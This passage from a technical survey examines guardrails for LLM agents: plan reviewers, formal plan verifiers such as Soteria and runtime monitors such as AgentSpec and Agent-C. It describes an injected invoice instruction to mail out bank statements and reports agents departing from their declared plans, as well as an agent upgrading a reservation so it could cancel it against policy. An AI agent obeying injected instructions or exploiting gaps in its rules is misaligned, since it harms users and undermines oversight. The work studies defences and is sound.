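A rule can use only the labels and patterns its author provided, but a language model can also interpret what a plan's steps mean together. In *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Safiron to review plans this way. An adapter first converts the plan from JSON, XML, a numbered list or another format into a standard one. Safiron then labels the plan harmless or risky, assigns any risk to one of eight categories and writes a short explanation.

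Unsafe plans are rare in practice, so Huang and colleagues built a generator, AuraGen, to produce them. It writes a harmless plan for a scenario and then adds a risk in one of four ways. It changes a single step, replaces several consecutive steps, cuts the plan short and gives it a harmful ending, or replaces the middle while keeping the original last step. The fourth method tests whether a reviewer checks the intermediate steps as well as the last one. A second model scores each altered plan for consistency, including whether the steps after the change still make sense.

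They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model on data from this generator, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict with the correct risk category, 0.5 for recognising a risky plan but naming the wrong category, and 0 for a wrong verdict. The mix of training plans mattered more than their number. Raising the share of harmful plans from 25% to 80% improved detection by 15 to 20 percentage points, while increasing the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 plans often added only two to five points.

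Pre-Exec Bench, built to test Safiron, has 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans. Eight open models wrote the plans and added the risks, and three human reviewers had to agree on every plan that was kept. The table shows the reported results converted to miss rates and false-block rates.

| Reviewer | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 2.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 92% |
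| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.7% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 31% |

GPT-5 caught nearly every risky plan, but only because it flagged nearly every plan. Llama Guard 3 and LlamaFirewall were not designed to review plans, and both were less accurate than labeling every plan harmless, which would have been right 60% of the time.

Safiron outperforms the general models on Pre-Exec Bench, but the comparison favours it. Safiron learned from plans with the same four kinds of change, whereas the general models, which date from 2025 or earlier, had no training in what the benchmark counts as a risk. Huang and colleagues say they kept the benchmark out of training, but they screened Safiron's training data with a filter trained on human reviewers' decisions to keep or discard benchmark plans. In a smaller, more independent test, two experts rewrote harmless plans from two multi-agent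 systems into harmful ones, giving 50 harmless and 50 harmful plans per system. Safiron with its adapter classified over 90% of them correctly.

Even a 7% false-block rate would be a nuisance in an office. Safiron's explanations are also less reliable than its detection of risky plans. It identified the right category for 65% of the risky plans it caught, so a user reviewing a flagged plan may see the wrong reason for the flag.

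### The five invoice cases as plans

In case A, the user wants a forged invoice in the summary. The plan reads files, writes files and sends an email, so it contains little that NEXUS would flag. If NEXUS requires confirmation for the email, the user who requested the forgery can give it. A model reviewer that receives the user's request along with the plan is more likely to recognise the fraud.

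In case B, an invoice contains an instruction to mail out bank statements. The agent writes its first plan before it opens the invoice, so that plan is clean and any verifier should approve it. If the agent then adds the bank statements to a new plan, a verifier has a good chance of catching the addition. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, NEXUS stopped every plan that already contained the injected step, whether the injection was polite, urgent or buried in a long document. The wording made no difference because NEXUS checked the plan's steps, not the document. The rules alone did just as well.

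Case C suits a plan verifier best. If the agent plans to archive the folder, upload the archive, make the link public and mail it, the plan contains the dangerous combination before any step runs. NEXUS could flag both the broad scope of the archive and the public link. However, the verifier also needs the information that the folder holds a payroll file, which the agent can't provide if it plans before listing the folder's contents.

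Case D usually gets through, because the plan itself is correct. Even if the plan contained the invented address, NEXUS's inspector would not compare it with the contacts. R-Judge includes a similar case, in which an agent searched for "Jason" and emailed the wrong Jason Smith. Hossain and colleagues suggest a rule that compares a recipient with earlier search results, but they have not tested it.

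In case E, the supplier list is for a fraud, but the plan is identical to an honest one. This is the clearest example of the AgentHarm problem, and adding detail to the plan can't solve it. A reviewer, like a filter, can catch the fraud only if the user mentions it, and the reviewer must also be given the request.

### When the agent changes its plan

A more general weakness of plan verification is that any tool result can lead the agent to change its plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) calls one-shot plans brittle because a call may fail or an early result may undermine later steps. Some models are designed to plan as they go. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes one that reviews each tool result and decides whether to revise its strategy before the next call.

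Agents also depart from their own written plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary agent loop. On three benchmarks covering household tasks, websites and software repairs, the agents completed the planned steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a fourth, WebArena, the range was 42% to 68%. The share was lowest for long plans. With DeepSeek-V4 on the Mind2Web benchmark, it fell from 73% for the shortest plans to 6% for plans of more than ten steps.

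These figures overstate plan compliance for the purposes of a safety check, because Oota and colleagues allowed extra actions between the planned steps. An agent could make an unapproved call and still count as having followed its plan. The verifier's approval does not cover departures from the plan, though they are not necessarily dangerous.

The harness can enforce a plan instead of leaving the model to follow it. Oota and colleagues built separate programs for different kinds of plan, including one that carries out a fixed plan and one that revises the remaining steps after each result. Task success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs. However, the best program for the household tasks executes several candidate plans and keeps the best result, which an office agent can't do when an action can't be undone, such as sending an email.

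Some tasks need little replanning. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that plan one call at a time with agents that write a full plan and replan only when a call fails. On about 3,000 questions that required lookups in databases or Wikipedia, the two were about equally accurate, and the full-plan agents used a half to a third as many tokens. This weakens the objection for well-defined tasks such as the monthly invoice summary. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to keep an advantage in exploratory or fast-changing tasks. Their agents also only looked things up, so a bad plan could do no damage.

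A step in their plans can also refer to the output of an earlier step, so the office agent's plan could give the recipient as "the result of step 4", the address lookup. If the harness fills in the value itself, the model cannot invent an address in the last call, which would prevent case D. A verifier can check this reference before the address is known. *Soteria* (2026), a system that proves that plans follow written rules, likewise tracks which results went into each value.

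When the agent has to replan, the verifier can check the new plan too. In AnovaX, if an important step fails, the model proposes a new batch of actions, and the same filter checks every batch before it runs. In case B, such a check could catch the bank statements when they first enter the plan. But each additional check can also interrupt sound work. If Safiron reviewed ten successive plans for a harmless task, with a false-block rate of 7% each time and independent errors, it would interrupt the task at least once about half the time. The verifier also needs a record of what has already run, because the remaining steps may look harmless on their own, as they did in the multi-turn sessions that NEXUS missed without its memory.

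The verifier could also check a plan in short segments. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes agents that plan only as far as their verified information allows from agents that plan all the way to the goal. An office agent of the first kind would start with a plan to list the folder and look up the accountant's address. Its second plan, for sending the files, could then name the payroll file and the real address, so the verifier would have the facts it lacked in cases C and D.

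A plan is worth checking because it shows what the agent intends to do next, and shorter segments show less of it. If the agent archives the folder in one segment and makes the link public in the next, the verifier can stop the second action but needs a record of the first. When each segment is a single call, the verifier becomes an action monitor. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in planning, where an agent that plans one step at a time stays closer to actual results but gives up the coherence of planning ahead.

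## Proving that a plan obeys written rules

A risk score or a reviewer model can be wrong about any particular plan. A proof covers less, but it establishes with certainty whether any path through the plan could break a given rule. That certainty holds only if the rule expresses what its author meant and the verifier has a correct description of the tools. If a description of PocketOS's tools had listed the deleted volume as test storage, a verifier could have proved that the deletion broke no rule about production data.

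Proofs are most useful for plans that branch. A plan with ten successive yes-or-no decisions can have 1,024 different paths, far more than anyone is likely to test. A verifier works out what must be true at each step, whichever way the earlier decisions went, so it doesn't have to run each path.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for a simple case, in which a developer has laid out the workflow in advance as a graph of steps. To check that a person approves every payment, for example, the verifier removes the approval steps from the graph and searches for a route from the start to the payment. Any route it finds skips the approval. In one test workflow, an agent could draft an email and skip the human review that should follow. Ten random runs never took this path, but the verifier found it.

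The search follows every connection in the graph, including some that the workflow's own conditions would never allow, so it can report violations that could not happen. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often it reports such violations. They also built all 18 test workflows themselves and included defects on purpose, so the results provide little evidence of how common such defects are in real products.

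### Rules about the order of actions

Many rules for agents concern the order of actions. Temporal logic expresses them by adding operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Xavier and colleagues use a handful of patterns. One forbids an action, such as dropping a database table. Another requires one action to follow another, sometimes within a fixed number of steps. For example, the agent must anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it. A third requires a condition to hold until something else happens. These patterns covered all 15 policies the team wrote, though the team had also designed the patterns.

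The program turns each rule into a small automaton, a machine that changes state as actions occur. A "never" rule needs two states, "not yet broken" and "broken". The verifier then searches the combinations of workflow step and automaton state. A 12-step workflow with one "never" rule has at most 24 combinations, so the search takes almost no time.

Most agents write a new plan for each task, so they have no fixed graph to check in advance. *Soteria* handles such plans, and its rules can also compare the data in different calls. One of its airline rules is that before cancelling a reservation, the agent must confirm that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. As a formula, this becomes

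$$\forall c : \text{Cancel}.\ \ \exists c' : \text{NoFlown}.\ \ c' \prec c \ \wedge\ c'.\text{id} = c.\text{id} \ \wedge\ c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

Every call $c$ that cancels a reservation must come after a call $c'$ that checked the flown status of the same reservation and returned "true" ($\prec$ means "happened before"). If the two reservation identifiers didn't have to match, the agent could check one reservation and cancel another.

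### Checking a cancellation plan before it runs

Soteria needs preparation for each new domain. A language model reads the policy documents and tool descriptions and drafts formulas like the one above. It also drafts a contract for each tool, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the results. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and add missing rules. This took Soteria's developers, at Princeton University and the software company Snowflake, a few hours for each of three domains.

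Suppose a user now asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123. In a simplified version of the airline's policy, customers may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. A language model acting as the planner writes a plan in a small programming language:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, refuse and stop.
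4. Cancel the reservation and finish.

Soteria treats this plan as a set of states connected by transitions. A transition can have a guard, which is a condition that must be true before the plan can take that transition. Step 3 has two guards, `hrs <= 24` and `hrs > 24`.

The verifier, Dafny, examines the plan without calling the airline's tools. For each state $s$, it builds a formula $\Sigma(s)$ that describes everything the plan guarantees about its variables at that point. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition to the formula, and a branch adds its guard. At step 4, for example, $\Sigma$ includes the fact that `hrs` is at most 24, but nothing about whether the passenger has flown.

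Soteria uses these formulas to prove three properties. The first is that every tool call meets the tool's precondition $P$. If the plan calls a tool with arguments $v$ under guard $g$, the verifier must show that

$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P(v)$$

The second property is progress, which means that the plan cannot get stuck. Every state must be reachable, and at least one of the guards $g_1, \ldots, g_n$ leading out of a state must always be true:

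$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow (g_1 \vee \cdots \vee g_n)$$

The cancellation plan passes this test because every number is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the planner had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", the plan would have had no branch for a booking made exactly 24 hours ago.

The third property is policy compliance. To check it, the verifier keeps a symbolic log of the order, arguments and results of the calls along each path. The log must satisfy all the policy formulas at every point where the plan can end. This plan fails because the log for the path that ends in a cancellation call contains no flown-status check, so the $c'$ that the formula requires does not exist.

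Soteria rejects the plan before the agent has called any tool and sends the planner a message identifying the broken rule. The planner can then insert the missing check after the lookup and resubmit the plan. In the main experiments, the planner had eight retries. If no version passes every test, Soteria continues with the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove.

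Requests that combine several procedures, such as a cancellation and a refund, need longer plans. Soteria therefore keeps a library of verified sub-plans that the planner can call like tools. The verifier relies on each sub-plan's contract, so it doesn't have to check the steps again. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without.

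The proofs have limits besides the accuracy of the tool contracts. Plans cannot contain loops. When a plan leaves a choice to a language model, such as picking flights with enough seats, the verifier assumes that the choice will meet a condition written in the plan, so Soteria has to check that condition when the model answers.

### The monitor at run time

Proving that a plan obeys the rules doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the plan. Soteria shows the agent the plan as a flowchart and removes branches as results rule them out, but the agent can still make a different call. A monitor therefore checks every call just before it runs, by adding it to the record of earlier calls and testing whether the extended record breaks a rule.

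If the agent tries to cancel RES123 without first running the flown-status check, the monitor blocks the call and reports which check is missing. The agent can then run the check and try again. All the values are known by this stage, so the monitor only compares entries in the record, which takes very little time.

The monitor can enforce the flown-status rule without a verified plan, but it is less effective for rules that require a later action. One rule in Soteria's tests requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. When the agent writes the file, the monitor has no violation to block, because the agent may still read it. If the task ends without that read, the monitor can only report the violation. The plan verifier can check before the agent starts that every path through the plan includes the read.

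Early verification also helps when an agent cannot undo its actions. For example, an agent might book a replacement flight and then try to cancel the old one when the policy forbids cancelling it. A monitor can stop the cancellation, but the customer now has two bookings. A verifier would have rejected a plan with an unconditional cancellation before the agent made either call.

### How Soteria performed

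Soteria's developers tested it on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer. They also used 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs involving files, documents and other tools. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent, a NeMo Guardrails setup in which a language model judges each call, and two systems that check calls against rules (AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts). The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without breaking a rule. Each pair of figures gives the result for the best of the four alternatives, then for Soteria.

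| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% / 60.0% | 20.2% / 35.1% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% / 62.0% | 38.6% / 45.6% | 2.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 70.0% | 31.6% / 56.1% | 4.7% / 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% / 88.0% | 46.5% / 90.4% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

Soteria's lead ranges from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, and *Soteria* reports no rule violations in any of the 207 tasks with any of the four models. The developers counted violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces, so the absence of violations mainly shows that the monitor works as designed. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results, so the rules probably fit these tasks better than new ones.

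The shared rules also affect the success rates, since an alternative loses credit for a completed task if it broke one of Soteria's rules. The benchmarks' own scoring ignores those rules, so it gives a more independent comparison. By that scoring, Soteria's completion rate on the airline and retail tasks was 0 to 37 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. On Toolathlon, Soteria tied with the best alternative for two models and scored about 12 points lower with both Claude models.

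With Opus 4.6, for example, the unguarded agent completed 13 of the 43 Toolathlon tasks and broke a rule in eight of them. Soteria completed eight tasks and broke no rules. Whether that is a good trade depends on the rules. Some prevent serious damage, such as deleting a database, while others require good habits, such as listing a folder before writing to it, and skipping that step may do no harm.

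Most of the results come from a single run per task. In a separate test, the developers ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Soteria again had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run. The gain in compliance is therefore more certain than the gain in completed tasks, at least for this model with so few retries.

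Soteria costs more when the agent talks to a customer, because it makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents, about four times as much as with the unguarded agent. With Opus 4.6, the cost rose from 32 to 80 cents. On Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan, Soteria cut the cost with Opus 4.6 from 97 to 43 cents, partly because the agent wasted fewer steps.

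### The contribution of each layer

The developers also tested Soteria on the 50 airline tasks, adding its parts one at a time. Each row in the table includes the parts from all the rows above it.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
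| With sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone prevented only three violations for each model. Adding sub-plans left GPT-5.4-mini with 12 violations, two more than before. Since nearly all plans with sub-plans passed verification in the other test, most of these violations probably happened when the agent deviated from its plan. Only the monitor brought the count to zero, so a proof about the plan isn't enough to ensure that the agent follows the rules during execution.

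The case for the proof is weaker. The experiment did not test the monitor without a verified plan, so it does not measure how much the proof adds once a monitor is running. Much of Soteria's advantage may come from giving the agent a plan at all, verified or not. On the retail tasks, the unguarded Opus 4.6 often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with all of them when it had Soteria's plan to follow.

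The need for a proof also depends on the rules. If a rule forbids an action or requires a check before it, the monitor can block the violation on its own. A proof matters more when a rule requires a later action, and for tasks with steps that are hard to undo. Soteria's developers do not report separate results for such tasks.

### Proving the checking program

If a monitor has to enforce the rules, a developer can also prove things about the monitor's own code. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, do this before the agent is in use. A user might write that the agent may not send email to addresses outside the company. A language model turns this into a short Python program that allows or denies an action, along with a formal statement of what the program must do. It also lists points that are unclear, which the user can settle. Automatic tests then catch ordinary bugs,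 and a verifier called Nagini tries to prove that

$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\ p\ \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

If the inputs satisfy the condition $C_{\text{pre}}$, the output of program $p$ will satisfy $C_{\text{post}}$. While the agent runs, the finished program checks each action before it takes effect.

The proof starts from the program's inputs, but the program cannot read these directly from the agent's messages, so another language model extracts them. In an example in VeriGuard's prompt, the text asks for an email to alex@example.com and "Dona Jhonson", and the extracted recipients include dona@example.com, an address that appears nowhere in the text. If an extracted address is wrong, the program will check the wrong email, even if it has been proved correct.

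On the Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, no attack succeeded against VeriGuard with any of the four models tested. A language model that judged the agent's actions from the same information also stopped every attack, but interfered more with the agent's work. With Claude Sonnet 4, the agent completed 68% of its tasks under that judge and 85% under VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one by one, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the formal proof, so the benchmark cannot show whether the proof improves protection.

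### Whether the rules are right

The main objection to all these systems is that the rules themselves may be wrong. A proof cannot detect this, so a plan that passes may give false confidence. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that VeriGuard's guarantee depends on users checking the formal constraints by hand.

Some published formal rules fail to enforce what they were meant to. Soteria's airline policy grants \$100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and \$50 for a delayed one. The corresponding formula accepts either amount in both situations, so Soteria could prove that a plan complies even if it pays double for a delay. Xavier and colleagues include a rule meant to ensure that software deployments are approved, but it only requires an approval to come after a deployment, so a workflow that deploys first and gets approval afterwards satisfies it.

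Rules can also be missing. In one of the airline tasks, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because the policy lets business customers cancel. Soteria's developers call this a workaround the policy does not permit, but none of their 24 airline formulas forbids it. An agent could satisfy every formula by paying for the upgrade with a card on the customer's profile, looking up the reservation again and confirming that the passenger has not flown before cancelling.

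Language models can make rules easier to write, but they also make mistakes. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem file gives the starting situation and the goal, which a conventional planning program can use to search for a solution. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% followed the syntax and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Many errors came from adding object types that the task's definitions did not use, so the low score may understate how well GPT-4o interpreted the descriptions.

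Newer models do much better on small problems from Planetarium, the benchmark Dantas and colleagues rely on when they call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave several models 60 Planetarium problems and let them revise their answers up to twice. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini produced a correct file for 27% of the problems, GPT-5.5 for 93% and Claude Opus 4.7 for all of them. Revision added little to the two stronger models' scores. The problems were fairly small, averaging about 13 starting facts, whereas most of the block-stacking problems in the full benchmark contain more than 40 facts in total.

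Results were less clear for problems with durations and quantities, such as fuel. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 matched the reference file in only 7% to 25% of cases, although automated checks accepted at least 93% of their files. The comparison is strict, so a correct file can fail to match. Rosa and colleagues did not determine how many of the non-matching files were wrong.

The evidence that a second language model can catch bad translations is poor. Rosa and colleagues had a model compare each file with the original description, then reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The model had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones.

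Safety rules look more like temporal formulas than PDDL problems, and translation results again depend on the model and the test. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a specialised translator that produced valid formulas 93.7% of the time but captured the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time. The best general model in that comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, reached 15.4%. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested more recent models with a few examples in the prompt and found nearly perfect results on most requirements, though some requirements kept failing. Models did best when a sentence had a clear trigger, response and time period for the response.

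Current models can probably translate a sentence like the flown-status rule into a formula correctly. Finding the rules that a policy leaves out is harder, and none of these translation tests measures it, because each one starts from a description of what the formula should contain. So an office that wants proofs still needs someone who understands both its work and the formulas.

### Rules for cases C, D and E

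A written rule could prevent case C, in which the agent puts the payroll file on a public link, for example by forbidding a public link to an archive unless an earlier check found no payroll data in it. This rule has the same form as the flown-status rule. Unlike NEXUS, the verifier does not need information about the folder's contents in advance, because it can require the plan to include a check and steps for both outcomes.

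The protection depends on the payroll check. If the tool looks only at file names, a salary list called "March summary" will pass, and the proof will rely on a false result. Someone must also have thought of the danger beforehand to write the rule. A simpler rule against all public links would need no such check, but it would stop the agent from sharing harmless files that are too large to attach.

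For case D, the invented address, a rule can compare the recipient with earlier search results, as Hossain and colleagues suggested. The verifier can prove that the plan takes the address from the search, and the monitor can compare the actual values in case the agent enters a different address in the last call. The rule would still allow a real address belonging to the wrong Jason Smith, since the search returned that one too.

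The rule has to be this specific. Soteria's rules for Toolathlon only require an email recipient's address to contain an "@", so the invented address would pass.

Such rules cannot catch Case E, in which the user wants a supplier list for a fraud, because a formula about the tool calls has the same result for the fraud as for an honest run. This holds even if the user mentions the fraud, unless that information becomes part of a tool call.

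A developer could add a field for an email's purpose and write a rule about it. Soteria's retail rules similarly require the reason for a cancellation to be "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". A customer with a different reason can still choose one of these, and a fraudster could likewise give an acceptable purpose for the supplier list.

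## Fixed rules that check each tool call before it runs

Soteria's violations fell to zero only when a monitor checked every call, and such a monitor can also run without a proof or even a written plan. An action monitor is a program that receives each tool call an agent proposes and decides whether the harness may carry it out. Yang describes AgentTrust, a monitor for agents that run commands and handle files, as a function of the history $h$ and the proposed action $a$. In simplified form:

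$$M(h, a) = v$$

The verdict $v$ is "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". The call runs if the verdict is "allow" or "warn", and goes to a person or a second check if it is "review". Many monitors use fixed rules, so the same call with the same history always gets the same verdict. Others use a language model to choose the verdict.

A sandbox limits which files, networks and machines a program can reach, but it does not judge what the program does within those limits. In Yang's example, an agent sends a customer database out through a permitted web connection without leaving its sandbox. A permission list names the tools an agent may use. In its simplest form it ignores the arguments, so a list that permits email permits it to any recipient. A monitor can check the recipient's address, but it can also misjudge a call, in which case a sandbox may still limit the damage.

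### A trigger, a condition and a response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for monitor rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. The trigger is an event such as a call to a particular tool, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The rule applies only if all its conditions are true. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, make the model reconsider or run a preset action. In the paper's first example, the agent is told to send \$100 to Bob, and it has to ask before it pays if the recipient is not a verified family member.

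A rule for case D, in which the agent invents the accountant's address, looks much the same:

```
rule @check_recipient
trigger
    SendEmail
check
    !recipient_in_contacts
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Somebody has to write `recipient_in_contacts`, a short function that takes the address from the call and searches the company's contacts for it. The invented address is not there, so the harness pauses and shows the call to the user, however believable the address looks. The rule also interrupts the user for every legitimate correspondent who is not yet in the contacts.

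Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot that received hazardous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a hazard category. With rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The results for a coding agent were more mixed. The agent wrote 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 they let through, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent had not written the requested bug. The researchers read the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary, even though all the instructions were risky.

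### Rules that remember earlier calls

A rule that checks one call at a time is too narrow for case C, in which the agent archives a folder containing a payroll file, uploads the archive, makes its link public and emails the link. Each call is ordinary office work, so the rule must either forbid all public links or allow this one.

A developer could write a function for an AgentSpec condition that searches the trajectory for earlier steps. AgentTrust has built-in patterns for only seven kinds of sequence. One matches an agent that reads a file of passwords, encodes it and posts the result to a website. Each of these steps might pass if checked separately.

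Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, offer a more general method called Agent-C. Its rules can require one tool call to come before or after another and can compare the data in the two calls. In one of their retail tasks, a customer wants to return a camera and gives her order number. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm her identity before looking up the order. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges each step, skipped this check, looked up the order and disclosed its details. The lookup was a normal call with correct arguments, and it broke the policy only because no identity check came before it.

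Agent-C's rule for this case requires that an earlier call found the user by email and that this user owns the order. The trajectory may not show who owns an order, so the tool's developer supplies a function that reads the owner from the shop's database. Another rule uses the same method to check refunds, which may go only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account even though its instructions included this policy.

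To check a call, Agent-C translates the rules into a logical formula $\Psi$ and the record of calls, with the proposed one added at the end, into a formula $T$. A solver called Z3 then tests whether

$$T \wedge \Psi$$

can be true, which means that at least one continuation of the run would obey every rule. If the agent looks up Sofia's order first, no continuation can help, because later calls cannot put an identity check into the past. The solver finds no solution and the call does not run. By contrast, the agent can still obey a rule that it must close every file it opens, so Agent-C lets it open the file and tests the rule again when the agent wants to finish. If the file is still open, the run ends with an error.

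With open-weight models, Agent-C checks the type of each argument as the model writes it and sends the call to the solver once all the arguments are there. If the solver rejects the call, Agent-C returns the model to the point before the call and lets it write another. GPT-5 and Claude do not expose the token probabilities that this requires, so for them Agent-C checks the complete call and prompts the model again if the call fails. Both methods enforce the rules, but on retail tasks the small model Qwen3-8B completed 42% of tasks with the first method and 37% with the second. The first method also used less output per model call, 359 tokens compared with 600.

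Kamath and colleagues used the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench and added 34 tasks in which the user tries to get something the policy forbids. Across all these tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that obeyed the rules from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table covers only the ordinary tasks.

| Model and tasks | Runs that obeyed the rules, unguarded | Tasks completed within the rules, unguarded | Tasks completed within the rules, Agent-C |
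|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

As with Soteria, the 100% mainly confirms that the monitor enforces the rules it has. The gain in completed tasks is smaller, between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points, but it shows that blocking calls did not make the agents fail more tasks than it helped them complete. The adversarial tasks provide stronger evidence for the monitor. In the retail ones, Sonnet 4.5 did what the malicious user wanted in five of 17 tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

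Kamath and colleagues also wrote the same policies as AgentSpec rules and tested AgentSpec and Agent-C with three open Qwen3 models. On average, 38% of runs obeyed the policies without a guard and 82% did with AgentSpec. AgentSpec failed to enforce some of the policies, such as the limits on flight cancellations. But with the largest Qwen3 model, it completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%). An ordinary task took that model an average of 333 seconds unguarded, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C.

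### Warnings before a rule is broken

A rule that fires just before a violation can be too late if, for example, a car no longer has room to brake. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate the danger earlier. In its household example, a robot turns on the stove and then leaves to fetch a parcel. Under the rule, the robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

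ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. From recorded runs, ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another. In the recordings for this example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of about 17%. The chance that a run stays safe from state $s$ is then the average over the possible next states $s'$:

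$$P_{\text{safe}}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, P_{\text{safe}}(s')$$

$P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0 for an unsafe state and 1 for a state that cannot lead to an unsafe one. The monitor responds when $P_{\text{safe}}$ falls below a threshold $\theta$. In one example, the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.86 and $\theta$ is 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the model's prompt. It can also stop the agent. The table shows results for a household agent running GPT-4o-mini.

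| Response | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the model, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warning the model at a strict threshold did better on both measures than stopping it at a loose one. The agent was nearly safe at the strictest setting because it finished almost no tasks.

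In a driving simulator, a threshold of 0.3 gave no false alarms on safe drives, and warnings came as early as 15.8 seconds before the violation. In one of the seven scenarios, however, the warning came only 0.01 seconds before. Raising the threshold to 0.7 produced some warnings more than 20 seconds ahead, but it also increased the false-alarm rate on safe drives to 100%.

ProbGuard learned each model from only 30 recorded runs. Wang, Wei and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and at least 530 for household tasks. The method also assumes that the future depends only on the current state, so it goes wrong if the facts chosen to describe that state leave out something important. It might suit a monthly invoice summary, which an office can record many times, but it has no runs to learn from when the agent gets a request it has never had before.

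Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules, citing ProbGuard's household result. They add that monitoring's guarantees so far cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

### Impossible actions and dangerous ones

Some monitors mainly prevent actions that could not work anyway. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for household robots that tracks what the robot has found, what it is holding and which containers are open. The robot must have found an object and have a free hand before it can pick the object up, and it must have opened a fridge before it can put something inside. The check is about 250 lines of Python and takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan.

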